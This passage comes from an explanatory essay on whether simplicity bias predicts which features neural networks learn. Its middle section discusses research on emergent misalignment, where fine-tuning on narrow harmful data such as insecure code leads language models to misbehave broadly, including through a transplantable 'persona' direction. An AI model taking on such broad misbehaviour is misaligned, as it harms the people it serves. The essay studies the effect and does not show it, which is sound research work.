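Their explanation is that the preference for simple rules has to grow fast enough to offset the larger number of complex ones. The number of rules with complexity K is roughly proportional to 2^K, so there are about 1,000 times as many rules of complexity 50 as of complexity 40. If the probability of each rule is proportional to 2^(−K), each rule of complexity 50 is about 1,000 times less likely than each rule of complexity 40, and the two groups are equally likely overall. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−K/2), each complex rule is only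 32 times less likely, so the complex group is about 32 times as likely as the simple one.

Even a strong simplicity bias can therefore be too weak. In a network with tanh units and widely spread starting weights, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule. The network still usually learned rules more complex than the target and made many more mistakes on simple targets. The pattern was similar in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where wider starting weights made the untrained networks' functions more complex and the trained networks less accurate on new images.

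This result supports the claim that ordinary networks have a strong simplicity bias. The prediction also isn't circular, because the researchers didn't need a trained network to make it. But they predicted only how complex the learned rule would be. The method doesn't distinguish between rules of the same complexity, so a designer could not have used it to predict whether a maze agent would follow the red channel or the green one.

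Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to what they call the first-order question, why networks with so many parameters generalise at all. They treat the effects of architecture, tuning and augmentation among networks that already generalise as a second-order question. Most of the failures to predict shortcuts fall under this second question. For example, a ResNet-50 that relies on texture and one that relies on shape both classify most ordinary photographs correctly, and they differ because of augmentation. A theory can correctly explain why both networks generalise without explaining why they rely on different features.

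### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A simplicity explanation is also attractive for one behavior of language models, which are much larger networks. Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples. Harmful examples from one narrow area can make the model misbehave more broadly, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

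Two rules fit such data equally well. The narrow rule is to behave badly in this one area and normally elsewhere, and the broad rule is to behave badly everywhere. The broad rule is shorter because it needs no condition about the subject. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, since the model has already learned much of what they require. A model pretrained on text about many kinds of bad behaviour may therefore need few extra bits to learn to behave badly in general.

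*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a result that fits this account. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause the effect. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two vectors:

W + uvᵀ

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the two vectors contain 10,000 numbers in total, compared with 25 million in the matrix. So the broad rule requires only a small change to the model. But the narrow rule might fit into an equally small adapter, and without testing that, the result does not show which rule is simpler.

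Changing the learning rate during training did not lead a model to the narrow rule either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one set of harmful data. None gave better behaviour on unrelated questions while fitting the training data at least as well. This suggests that the broad rule is easy to find and the narrow one hard, at least for this model and data.

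However, the fine-tuning method does matter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, traced the effect in the language model Qwen2.5-32B to one direction in its internal activity, which they describe as a persona. Adding this direction to a related model was enough to cause broad misbehaviour at a rate of 2.83 per cent. The paper compares training small adapters with training all the weights, and whether fine-tuning used the direction depended on the method. Each rule has the same length under both methods, so length cannot explain the difference. A measure of simplicity calculated separately for each method might explain it, but researchers would again have to fit that measure to the learner.

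The explanation also came after the discovery. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The broad rule looks obviously shorter now, but researchers who knew the theory of simplicity bias had not used it to warn of the result. To do that, they would first have had to think of the broad rule as a candidate.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for fine-tuning, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a change is. Researchers could use prequential coding to measure the code length of the narrow and broad rules on separate data sets. They could then predict that a model will learn the rule with the shorter code when both fit, and test that prediction instead of explaining the result afterwards.

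### What each measure would have predicted

The table applies the measures to the earlier cases. "Rule alone" means comparing the two rules by length or number of linear pieces. "Compression" means the two-part total, with description lengths fitted to the network. Nobody has calculated those totals except for the grammar scores, so the rest of that column gives what the theory implies under the stated conditions.

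| Competing features | What networks used | Rule alone | Another measure | Compression | What a designer had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feature or slabs, both always right | Linear feature | Linear feature | Small weights: both equally | Linear feature, if it costs less | Each feature's cost to the network |
| Noisy linear feature or perfect slabs | Linear feature | Linear feature | None calculated | Slabs, given enough examples | The slabs' cost, including interference from the linear feature |
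| Texture or shape in ImageNet | Texture with random crops, shape with strong augmentation | Depends on the definition | Linear decodability: shape | Texture, if crops make it more predictive | How often each cue is right after augmentation |
| Large or small object | Large, even when somewhat less predictive | Tie | Small weights: large | Large, if its lower cost outweighs its errors | The cost of each size to the network |
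| Digit or photograph, with a learned activation function | More use of the photograph for a time, then mainly the digit | Digit | Complexity of untrained networks: at most the direction of the shift | Depends on costs with that function | The activation function and when training stops |
| Digit or dim pixel | Digit with SGD, pixel with Muon | Pixel | Strength of the feature: digit first with SGD, no clear order with Muon | Can differ between optimizers | Costs under each optimizer, and batch size |
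| Red or green channel in a maze | Varied with seed and background | Tie | None calculated | Tie, unless the background favours one | Contrast with the background, and the effect of the seed, which no measure supplies |
| Word order or sentence structure | Often structure, with language modelling on varied data | Word order | None calculated | Structure on varied data | The candidate grammars and the training objective |
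| Race or signs of disease in X-rays | Unknown, though networks can detect race | No prediction | None calculated | No prediction | What the signs of race are and how to isolate them |
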